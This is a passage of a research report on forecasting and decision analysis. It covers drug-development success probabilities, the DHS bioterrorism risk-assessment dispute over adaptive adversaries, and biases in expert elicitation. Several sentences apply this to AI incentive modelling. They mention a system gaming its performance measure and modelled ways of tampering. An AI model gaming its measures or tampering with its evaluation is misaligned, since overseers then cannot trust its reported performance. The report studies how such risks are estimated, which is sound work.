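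100 + 127/2 ≈ $163 million.

The company expects $163 million and gets $100 million. If it chose among ten equally good projects, the highest estimate would average about $215 million. Considering more alternatives is still good practice, because real alternatives differ and some are better than the current plan. But the more alternatives a company compares, the less it should trust the highest estimate.

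Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what the company would have expected before studying the project:

revised value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean).

The weight w is the variance of true values across projects, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation errors. If true values vary around $100 million with a standard deviation of $50 million, w is 2,500/(2,500 + 5,625), or about 0.31, and an estimate of $163 million becomes about $119 million. If all the projects are worth the same, w is zero and the company should ignore the estimates. To work out w, a company needs to have kept its old forecasts so that it can measure its past errors.

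### Checking forecasts against trials

*Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes the company's approach and evaluates 26 years of its probability assessments. It is probably the closest thing to a direct answer to how a drug company's estimates have held up. But the full article must be bought from the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, and the public abstract gives no results, so readers can't tell from the open record whether Lilly's probabilities were well calibrated.

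The best publicly available evidence comes from forecasts by the people who run trials. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials and asked how likely each trial was to get a statistically significant result on its primary outcome, to recruit as many patients as planned and to finish on time. Investigators of 740 trials answered, and the researchers then waited for the outcomes.

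They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An investigator who gives a trial an 80% chance of success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
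| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant primary result (104 trials) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finished on time (536 trials) | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the score for giving every trial the same probability, based on the record of other trials. For recruitment and timing, those other trials were registered in the same years as the ones in the study, so an investigator could not have known their results. Giving every trial a 50% chance requires no hindsight, and the investigators did no better than that on the primary outcome and much worse on recruitment and timing.

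Still, the investigators knew something about which treatments were likely to work. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, the investigator of the successful trial had stated the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But their optimism cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Benjamin and colleagues attributed 0.064 of the Brier score to poor calibration. Subtracting it leaves about 0.19, which would have beaten both benchmarks. That figure is a best case, because the correction was fitted to the same 104 trials used to score it.

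The equivalent subtraction leaves 0.11 for the forecasts of finishing on time. Giving every trial a 13.4% chance, the share that did finish on time, would have scored about 0.12. The investigators therefore had almost no idea which trials would be late, and their forecasts would have improved mainly from knowing that most would be.

Only 16.7% of those invited took part, and investigators who enjoy making forecasts may differ from the rest. More important here, about 78% of the trials with a primary result had no commercial sponsor, and many tested something other than a drug. Answering a five-minute survey as an academic is also different from what a company does before it spends $200 million. The study is good evidence that people close to a trial are too optimistic about it, but weaker evidence about companies that have analysts to challenge those people.

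### How Novartis builds a probability of success

Many drug companies start with an industry benchmark, such as the share of similar drugs that get from phase 3 to approval, and let the project team adjust it for the drug's particular features. Hampson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Novartis, object that these adjustments are open to bias and will be inconsistent across teams. It is also hard to see where the final number came from, and the method makes poor use of data from the drug's own trials. Novartis has replaced it with a calculation that keeps the benchmark but limits the team's freedom to adjust it.

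The probability feeds directly into the investment decision through the formula

expected net present value ≈ probability of success × value of rewards − cost,

with rewards and costs both discounted to the present. Success here means more than approval. The drug must also work well enough for health systems and insurers to pay for it.

The calculation starts with a success rate for drugs of the same type in the same disease area, estimated from statistical models of past programmes. Novartis then combines this rate with the phase 2 results. In doing so, it has to deal with a problem related to the optimizer's curse, because companies take drugs into phase 3 when they did well in phase 2, and some did well partly by luck.

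Successful phase 2 trials can greatly exaggerate a drug's effect. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that achieves its target effect, but the drug actually has only half that effect. The estimate has to reach 70% of the target to be statistically significant, so any successful trial of this drug exaggerates its effect by at least 40%. The estimates from successful trials will average about 92% of the target. A review of Pfizer's portfolio proposed cutting all phase 2 estimates by 10%. Hampson and colleagues reject this proposal because the exaggeration depends on the size of the trial and on how well the drug works.

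The alternative is to start from a sceptical assumption. Before using the phase 2 data, the model assigns some probability to the drug having no useful effect and the rest to its effect being close to the target. Novartis sets these probabilities so that a standard development programme would succeed as often as similar ones have in the past. The phase 2 data then shift the probabilities, and a large trial shifts them more than a small one. Finally, the model simulates thousands of phase 3 trials and counts how many succeed.

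Novartis relies on expert judgment for risks it lacks the data to estimate. For those that remain after phase 3, such as manufacturing problems or a disagreement with the regulator, the team rates its project low, medium or high on five scales. A fixed formula converts the ratings into an adjustment to the probability estimate. Novartis derived the formula by asking senior staff how many of 100 imaginary programmes with a given set of ratings would fail, and used 30 of their replies. Because the formula is fixed, a team can skew the adjustment only by shading its ratings.

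Hampson and colleagues estimated the chance of success for an anonymised heart, kidney or metabolic drug. The simulated chance of a significant phase 3 result was 57%. Requiring the effects to be commercially useful lowered this to 50%, accounting for possible safety problems lowered it to 48%, and the remaining hurdles lowered it to 38%. Multiplying the industry benchmarks for passing phase 3 and winning approval gives 62%. The paper's estimate is lower partly because it defines success more strictly. The paper doesn't report how the drug turned out.

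A second example does have a known outcome. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot on fevipiprant, an asthma drug whose phase 3 trials were nearly complete but hadn't yet reported. Phase 2 had shown that the drug reduced a type of white blood cell in patients' sputum. Phase 3 would measure asthma attacks, so someone had to judge how much reducing those cells would reduce attacks.

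Five Novartis experts spent four hours estimating the drug's effects, using a structured protocol called SHELF. They jointly estimated that if the drug cut the cell count by 65%, close to what phase 2 suggested, asthma attacks would fall by about a third, with a 30% chance of a fall greater than 40%, the company's target. They also thought the drug had almost no chance of meeting a second target, for lung function. The calculated probability of success was 4%. The drug missed both targets in the trials, and Novartis did not apply for approval in asthma.

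The industry benchmarks for this drug gave a 60% chance of passing phase 3 and then a 94% chance of approval, or 56% overall. The experts' 4% was the better forecast, but this is one case, and Holzhauer and colleagues warn against making too much of it. The experts also had information that didn't exist when Novartis decided to start phase 3 four years earlier. Their estimate depended heavily on the definition of success. With a target of 30% fewer attacks and no requirement for lung function, the same judgments gave 41%.

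GSK also routinely elicits expert judgments about a drug's effect during development, as Dallow, Best and Montague described in 2018. Neither company's method has a published score across many drugs comparable to the one for the investigators. Hampson and colleagues say their experience leads them to believe the new estimates are more accurate, which is reasonable but only an impression from a pilot.

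They also acknowledge that the method struggles with very new kinds of medicine, such as a new type of gene therapy, because the industry benchmark may be irrelevant. In those cases, they suggest asking experts about the drug's effect directly. That removes the part of the calculation that restrained the experts' optimism.

### Who gains when a project continues

A better calculation doesn't change which answer people want. In the invented example, phase 3 costs $200 million and success is worth $1 billion, so the company should go ahead only if the probability of success is above 20%. Suppose the project's manager privately thinks it is 10%, which means going ahead has an expected loss of $100 million. If the manager's bonus depends on starting phase 3, the manager earns more by reporting 25%, and a failure would surprise nobody, since most drugs fail.

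Da Rin and co-authors (2025) study this kind of pay, which companies tie to a project's progress. It appeals to employers because a drug may take 15 years to reach the market, and few employees will wait that long for a reward. But the company partly decides whether a project progresses, and the manager's own forecast influences that decision.

People also have motives other than money for continuing a project. Guenzel and Liu (2024) study excess commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a project after its prospects stop justifying the cost. The $50 million that the company spent on phase 2 shouldn't affect its decision about phase 3, since the money is gone either way, but the people who asked for it may find that hard to accept. Peck and colleagues titled a 2015 paper *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* Stopping a project means telling colleagues that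 years of their work won't lead to a medicine, which is hard to do when the next trial might still go better.

Companies can set up their process to avoid some of this. SmithKline Beecham required a plan for ending each project, so someone had to work out what stopping would involve. Three of Novartis's five asthma experts came from outside the project. The company was less careful with the heart, kidney or metabolic drug, where three of the four experts came from the project team. Holzhauer and colleagues recommend inviting senior leaders with strong positive opinions to submit their evidence before a workshop, so that the experts can examine it with the rest of the evidence.

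These motives also distort the record companies would use to check their forecasts. Hampson and colleagues note that companies often give "strategic reasons" for ending a programme, and suspect that this can mean the drug was unsafe or didn't work. When a programme stops before its next trial, there is also no outcome to compare with its last forecast. Novartis could check its 4% estimate for fevipiprant only because the trials were already under way. If the company had calculated 4% four years earlier and acted on it, it might have saved the cost of phase 3 but would never have learned whether the estimate was right.

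## What happened when defence analysts modelled an intelligent adversary?

Defence analysts often have to predict people who watch what the defender does and change their plans, whereas an oil reservoir or a drug doesn't respond to a company's forecast. Modelling an AI system's incentives resembles the defence problem, because the system's best action may depend on its developer's tests and safeguards.

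The first influence diagrams already dealt with intelligent adversaries. Analysts drew them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*. They wanted to estimate the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting.

A decision tree couldn't represent all the ways in which events in the region might unfold. Suppose a model has ten uncertain events with three possible outcomes each. The full tree ends in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, and experts might have to supply a probability distribution at each of its 29,524 branching points. An influence diagram of the same problem has ten chance nodes. If each node depends directly on at most two others, the experts have to supply at most 90 distributions, nine per node.

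At first, the analysts only wanted to build smaller trees with fewer probabilities to assess. They found that the diagrams also helped analysts, subject experts and policy makers talk to each other, presumably because an expert on one government could check the arrows around a single node without reading thousands of branches.

A diagram like this would normally show a foreign government's choice as a chance node, because its users don't control that choice. More than thirty years later, American analysts disagreed about whether that convention is safe when an adversary is planning an attack.

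### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security began with a much simpler method. Banks (2008), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, describes how a small group listed as many threats as it could and rated each from 1 to 5 for ease and for destructiveness. The group's leader then briefed the White House on any threat with a combined score of at least nine out of ten. Banks, a statistician at Duke University, calls this method crude but not foolish.

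In April 2004 a presidential directive called for a formal assessment of biological threats every two years, to guide spending on biodefence. The US Department of Homeland Security hired the Battelle Memorial Institute and completed the first assessment in 2006, ranking 28 biological agents by risk.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the model as an event tree, a decision tree in which every branching point is a chance event. The branches covered a terrorist group's decision to attack, its choice of target and pathogen, its attempt to acquire the pathogen, and the consequences. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, and computer simulations estimated the casualties. For each path through the tree, the model multiplied the probabilities together and then by the casualties.

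The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's 2008 report, *A Call for Change*, recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. The review committee mainly objected that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as if those choices were storms or reactor failures. It concluded that the probability of an intelligent adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

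Parnell, who chaired the committee, and four other members also argued in their commentary that if experts had assessed the September 2001 attacks this way, they would have given small probabilities to both the target and the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weak because the model adds up all the paths through the tree, so the total can still be large even when each path has a small probability. The objection about adaptation is much stronger because it affects which defence the model recommends.

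### Defending one of two targets

Suppose an attack on target A would kill 1,000 people and an attack on target B would kill 800. Experts give a 0.7 probability that the next attack will be on A and 0.3 that it will be on B. The defender can spend its whole budget on A, which cuts deaths there to 100, or split the budget, which halves deaths at both.

| Defence | Expected deaths with fixed attack probabilities | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier target |
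| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 940 | 1,000 (at A) |
| Everything on A | 310 | 800 (at B) |
| Split between A and B | 470 | 500 (at A) |

Protecting A saves 630 lives if the attack probabilities are fixed, but only 200 if the attacker sees the defence and moves to B. The recommendation also changes from spending the whole budget on A to splitting it, which is much better against an attacker who adapts.

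Fixed probabilities don't always exaggerate the benefit. An attacker who had settled on A and never noticed the defence would kill 100 people instead of 1,000, so protecting A would save 900 lives.

The fixed model is flawed because it has no arrow from the defence to the attack. A chance node could represent the attacker well if the model included that arrow and the experts gave separate probabilities for each defence. If they thought the attack would move to B with probability 0.9 once A was protected, expected deaths would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 800 = 730.

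Those probabilities are hard to judge, though. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, influence diagrams, game theory and several other methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They concluded that assessing an attacker's likely choices directly is complex, particularly when the attacker adapts to the defence, and that breaking the judgment into parts helps. They compared the methods' assumptions and their results on illustrative examples, so the comparison doesn't show which method best predicts what real attackers do.

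### Drawing the attacker's choice as a decision

The alternative is to make the attacker's choice a decision node and work out what the attacker would do. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) did this for bioterrorism in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. In their model, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses an attack, and the defender responds with whatever it has prepared.

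The committee's report contains a similar model, and the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* illustrates it with anthrax. The defender might buy 100 million doses of either of two vaccines. After an attack, it can hand out vaccine only if it bought some beforehand. The analyst solves the problem backwards, starting with the best response to each attack under each investment. The analyst then finds the attack that would do the most damage under each investment despite that response, and finally chooses the investment that minimizes this damage.

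The two sides want opposite things, which an ordinary influence diagram can't represent. The model works around this by using a single measure, damage to the United States, which the attacker maximises and the defender minimises. The committee thought this was a reasonable description of al-Qaeda, citing a captured training manual. It also argued that the assumption is safe because, if the attacker wants something else, the damage can only be lower than the model's figure.

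The calculated damage is an upper limit if the model includes every attack and predicts their consequences correctly. But a defender who prepares for the worst case may spend a lot of money on attacks that nobody intends to carry out.

Parnell and his co-authors still saw a role for probabilistic analysis in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks, according to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), a press release about their paper. They also said that their model needed only a change of perspective, not a major programme of research into adversaries. That is because the model assumes what the attacker wants, much as Everitt and colleagues assume that an AI system optimises its reward.

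The committee offered some evidence that the approach was practical. In an appendix, the National Research Council says that staff and students at the Naval Postgraduate School validated related models in more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure. Those studies show that analysts can build and solve such models for real systems, but not that attackers behave as the models predict.

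### The case for expert probabilities

DHS (2008) replied to a draft before the report came out. It argued that the experts had taken terrorists' aims and intelligence into account when they gave their probabilities. When the two sides met in February 2007, committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed that this was entirely possible.

This answer is good for judging which attack is most likely today, but less good for guiding spending on new defences, which was the whole purpose of the assessment. An expert's probability reflects the defences the expert had in mind, and it may be out of date as soon as the government adds a new one.

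DHS's criticism of the alternative was stronger. A model in which the attacker always picks the deadliest option assumes that the attacker knows which option that is. Biological attacks have many complicated steps, and the department pointed out that even the US government, after a decade of sophisticated modelling, couldn't always predict the consequences. A realistic model would need estimates of the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody had data on those. Terrorist organisations' complex objectives are also hard to reduce to a single number.

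The department's position had some independent support from a poll of leading risk analysts and a literature review, which it commissioned from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. The department read their findings as showing that using judged probabilities for terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst debatable, which didn't justify discarding the assessment. The department also said that a simpler analysis, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. That agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but two models built for the same assessment could easily rest on the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists.

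Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, made the fuller case. They defended the formula

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences of success

as a useful first indicator. All probabilities depend on what the person judging them knows, they argued, and in this respect terrorism is no different from a flood or an engineering failure.

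Neither side was neutral. Steven Bennett, the second author, had managed the department's assessment. According to the department, Parnell had been presenting his own model at conferences as the best solution. Another committee member, Gerald Brown, had co-written one of the other alternatives in the report. The draft report said that Parnell's model resolved all the major deficiencies, but the published version said only that it had the potential to.

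### An attacker who does research

Brown then challenged the claim that terrorism resembles other hazards. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that attackers act on their own information, which the defender's experts may not have. Even perfectly calibrated experts could therefore recommend the wrong defence.

In their main example, both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. B is more likely to succeed, so an analyst who stops there will recommend concentrating on B. That saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both.

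Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting against both now saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The best defence changes only because the attacker can learn something before choosing. The probabilities of success and the attacker's aims stay the same. An influence diagram can represent what the attacker learns with an information arrow into the attacker's decision, but the analyst has to know that the arrow belongs there.

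A record of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent this one:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as likely as type A to succeed for both groups of attackers. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite group usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen defences against type A, and if this pushes attackers towards type B, their success rate will roughly double.

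The analysis itself can also change what attackers do. An attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks might avoid the top two, because the defender is ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, leaving the third as the most likely. Another attacker might trust the ranking and choose the attack rated most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have followed that too.

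One of their conclusions is doubtful. They say the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both attacks thoroughly, because the attacker then gives up if neither would work. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. But the attacker now attacks only when the attack will succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who does no research and tries B.

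Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list. This protects the defender against its own ignorance, but a long enough list will make almost any precaution look worthwhile.

### What it costs to assume the worst

Banks worked through an example of that cost at the Food and Drug Administration in 2002 and 2003, when the US government was deciding how to prepare for a smallpox attack. He considered four defences and three attack scenarios. Experts supplied ranges for the costs, and a computer drew 100 sets of costs from them.

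For each set, Banks found the best defence by two rules. Minimax picks the defence whose worst outcome costs least. The other rule picks the defence with the lowest expected cost, using attack probabilities that depend on the defence. For instance, the probability of a major attack was 1% if the government only stockpiled vaccine and 0.1% if it vaccinated nearly everyone. The costs below, in billions of dollars, come from one simulated set.

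| Defence | No attack | Minor attack | Major attack | Expected cost | Times best by minimax | Times best by expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockpile vaccine | 1.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 2.37 | 13 | 99 |
| Add disease surveillance | 2.7 | 5.6 | 15.1 | 2.86 | 21 | 0 |
| Also vaccinate first responders | 2.7 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 2.85 | 27 | 0 |
| Vaccinate nearly everyone | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.41 | 39 | 1 |

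Under minimax, the best option was most often to vaccinate nearly everyone. The vaccine kills one to three people per million, so in a country of about 290 million this would have killed roughly 300 to 900 people to prevent an attack that might never come. Under expected cost, the stockpile was almost always the best option.

That recommendation wasn't robust either. When Banks raised the probability of a major attack against a stockpile-only defence from 1% to 10%, and raised the other probabilities too, the stockpile came out best in only 15 of the 100 sets. No intelligence analyst had contributed to the original or the revised probabilities. The published version, in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, warns that the exercise used preliminary and unvalidated data. The exercise still shows how much the choice of rule matters. Minimax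 requires no estimate of the chance of an attack, but it treats a remote possibility as if it were certain.

The agency's managers also limited the exercise by ruling out the option of not stockpiling vaccine at all. Banks wanted to include this option, which he thought might have had the lowest expected cost.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in 2009, is a compromise between the two camps. It assumes that the attacker makes the best choice given their own aims and beliefs, but that the defender doesn't know what those are. The defender assigns probabilities to the possible aims and beliefs, then uses these to calculate how likely each attack is.

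In the example with two targets, suppose the defender has put everything into protecting A. There is a 50% chance that the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible and has noticed the defence, so will attack B instead. There is a 30% chance that the attacker has the same aim but hasn't noticed the defence, and a 20% chance that the attacker wants A for its symbolic value. In both of these cases, the attacker will choose A. Expected deaths are 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 100 = 450.

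If the defender splits the budget instead, all three attackers choose A and kill 500 people. Protecting A alone is now slightly better, although the worst-case model recommended splitting the budget. Splitting becomes better again once the probability that the attacker moves to B exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Analysts can then debate whether that probability exceeds 57%, which is more useful than debating whether terrorists are "intelligent".

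*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) uses continuous ranges for the attacker's aims and beliefs instead of three types. A computer draws one set of aims and beliefs, works out the best attack for someone who holds them, and repeats this many times. An attack's probability is the share of draws in which it is the best one. The defender then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility, as in any other decision analysis.

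The method becomes harder when the attacker can't see the defence. Rios and Rios Insua give the example of undercover marshals on aircraft. The defender thinks a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals on board and 80% without them. Would-be hijackers have to guess whether the defender will put marshals on board. To predict what they will do, the defender has to estimate how they see the defender's problem, including what they think the defender expects of them, and so on without end.

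Game theorists usually stop this regress by assuming that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, or at least share the same probabilities about them. Rios and Rios Insua reject that assumption as unrealistic for enemies who try to conceal information. They model as many levels as the defender has information about, then put a deliberately vague distribution at the last level and test whether changing it alters the recommendation.

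No regress arises when the attacker sees the defence before choosing. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* gives the example of an airport that installs body scanners. A terrorist can look at the checkpoint, so he doesn't need to guess the authority's aims, although the authority still has to judge his.

All these calculations assume that the attacker chooses the best option available, given some set of aims and beliefs. They also leave out attacks that the analyst hasn't thought of. The committee therefore recommended red teaming, in which people play terrorists and try to win. Banks suggests a way to estimate how many attacks red teams have missed. Two teams work independently, and the estimated total is the number of attacks one finds times the number the other finds, divided by the number both find. If one team finds 40 attacks, the other finds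 30 and they have 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. Between them they have found 50, so about ten are missing. The formula assumes that every attack is equally easy to think of. Since both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, the true number missing is probably higher.

### Who could check the model

Analysts can eventually check their forecasts about oil fields and clinical trials against the results. Bioterrorist attacks have been too rare for that, so the quality of the assessment depended on people inspecting the model. The department had classified the assessment as secret, though it later released parts for the review.

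The committee had at first judged the method favourably, calling it "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report. It said its view changed because it only later received the full assessment. The department answered that the chair and one other key member had copies in October 2006, months before the interim report appeared. It also complained that the report's outside peer reviewers couldn't read the assessment and had to rely on the committee's description of it.

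Some of that description was apparently wrong. According to the department, the committee criticised a disease model under consideration for 2008, not the one used in 2006, when only six of the 28 agents had a model of that type. Banks told an audience that the probabilities at a branching point didn't add up to one. The department said they did, because its software broke each choice into a series of two-way splits. Although this is purely a question of arithmetic, readers can't easily settle it without access to the assessment.

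The department admitted one mathematical error, in a formula for repeated attacks, but said it had no effect on the results. The error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor, and the assessment reported each risk only as a share of the total, so the factor cancelled out. But the committee had objected to reporting risks this way because it hides how large they are. The department replied that officials wanted only the relative figures. Those may be enough to rank threats, but an official deciding whether a vaccine is worth its price needs to know how many lives it would save.

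DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. The 2008 version added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment, but it still reported relative risk, using a formula that Pollock had helped the department improve. The five committee members wrote that none of the changes would alter their judgment of the method. Inknowvation's *TRAnalyst* (2009) records that in 2009 the department also funded a prototype that added decision analysis to its existing methods and was meant to represent intelligent adversaries.

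Decision models had problems outside homeland security too. In 2008, Dillon-Merrill and colleagues published a study of common pitfalls in the models used by the US Department of Defense. Three years later, Brown and Cox complained that the Department of Homeland Security was still promoting attack probabilities judged by experts and requiring grant applicants to submit charts of threat against consequence.

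## How do expert probabilities go wrong, and which elicitation methods help?

The two sides of the bioterrorism dispute disagreed about which probabilities experts should supply, but both needed experts to estimate some of them, such as the chance that an attack would succeed. Nearly every decision analysis needs experts for some probabilities. Psychologists have tested such judgments since the 1960s and keep finding the same few errors, among professionals as well as students. Elicitation, the structured questioning of experts to obtain probabilities, consists largely of precautions against those errors.

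### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration. The experimenters spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

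Unlike the wheel, a professional's anchor usually has some bearing on the question. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents to value a house they had visited, giving them identical information except for the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at about $114,000 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $129,000. A listing price is some evidence of value, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake. But few agents named it among their main considerations, and an analyst can't correct for an influence that the expert doesn't report.

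Elicitation also creates anchors. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) warns that doctors who estimate patient outcomes with and without a treatment are likely to anchor one estimate on the other.

An expert's own best guess might also act as an anchor. Someone who starts from a best guess and adjusts outwards to find a P10 and a P90 may stop too soon, leaving the range too narrow. Several protocols therefore ask for the extremes first, but the evidence for this is mixed. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found that people who first wrote down their own best estimate gave better ranges than people who didn't, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, got wider and more accurate ranges by asking for the low and high ends as two separate questions,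 perhaps because each question sends people looking for different reasons. Asking for extremes first takes no extra effort and may help, but it isn't proven to prevent overly narrow ranges.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Overprecision means stating ranges that are too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them too often. In the late 1960s, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the answers to factual questions. *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* reports that about 34% of the answers fell outside these ranges, when 2% should have. After the students had seen their scores, 19% fell outside on a new set of questions. Another group gave 99.8% ranges, and about 40% of the answers fell outside those.

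Capen, an oil company engineer, gave a similar test to more than a thousand people at meetings of petroleum engineers and described it in *The Difficulty of Assessing Uncertainty* (1976). On average, about two-thirds of the correct answers fell outside the engineers' ranges. That share changed little whether Capen asked for a 30% range or a 98% range, so the stated percentage was almost useless to a reader. Four decades later, the Norwegian operators' forecast ranges were also too narrow, though by less.

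The wording of a question can change whether people are overconfident or underconfident about the same quantities. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to state, for 24 quantities, values that the true figure had a 10% chance of falling beyond. The true figures fell beyond those values 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group received typical values from the first group and judged the chance that the true figure lay beyond each one. Their answers averaged 34%, but the true figures lay beyond the values 26% of the time, so this group was underconfident.

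Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) used this sensitivity in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. They asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and only then asked how confident they were that the truth lay within the range. When the researchers converted these ranges to 80% intervals, the intervals contained the truth about 68% of the time. They were still too narrow, but much better calibrated than those of the students or the petroleum engineers.

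### Causes left out, and outcomes cut up

The next two errors come from the layout of the question. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some saw the full diagram, while others saw one with three of the main branches removed. The second group should have moved the probability of the missing causes into the branch for all other problems.

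| Reason the car won't start | Full tree | Pruned tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery charge | 0.264 | 0.432 |
| Starting system | 0.195 | removed |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | removed |
| Other engine problems | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Vandalism | 0.051 | removed |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 |

People who could see the removed branches gave them a total probability of 0.39, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 0.47 when those branches were removed. It rose only to 0.14, and people assigned the rest of the probability to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics made the same mistake. People also gave a cause more probability when its branch was split in two.

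Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed as a general explanation that people start by assigning equal probability to every listed outcome and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The judged probability of an event therefore depends on how many other outcomes the analyst lists. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it persisted even among leading experts in decision analysis.

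Suppose an engineer believes there is a 10% chance that a system will game its performance measure. Suppose also that the probability the engineer states always gives 30% weight to an equal split among the listed outcomes and 70% weight to the engineer's belief. If the analyst lists two outcomes, "games the measure" and "doesn't", the engineer will say 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%. If the analyst divides "doesn't" into four kinds of good behaviour, there are five outcomes, and the engineer will say 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 13%.

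In both cases the analyst influences the answer before the expert gives one. Whoever draws an influence diagram chooses which causes get a node and how many outcomes each node has. A cause without a node gets almost no probability, and adding an "other" category recovers only a little of what is missing. An incentive model that omits one way of tampering will therefore make the remaining ways look more likely than they are, and the total may still look complete. A developer who wanted a risk to look small could do so by choosing the categories, without changing any of the experts' numbers. Analysts can check for this effect by giving different experts different divisions of the same outcomes and measuring how much their answers differ.

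### Interviews and workshops

*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes a standard interview for a single expert, developed by analysts at the Stanford Research Institute. In the first of its five stages, the interviewer explains the purpose and looks for any reason the expert might have to skew the answer, such as the possibility that a forecast could later become a sales target. The two then define the quantity precisely enough to pass the clarity test. Next, the interviewer asks what the expert is basing the judgment on, which reveals likely anchors.

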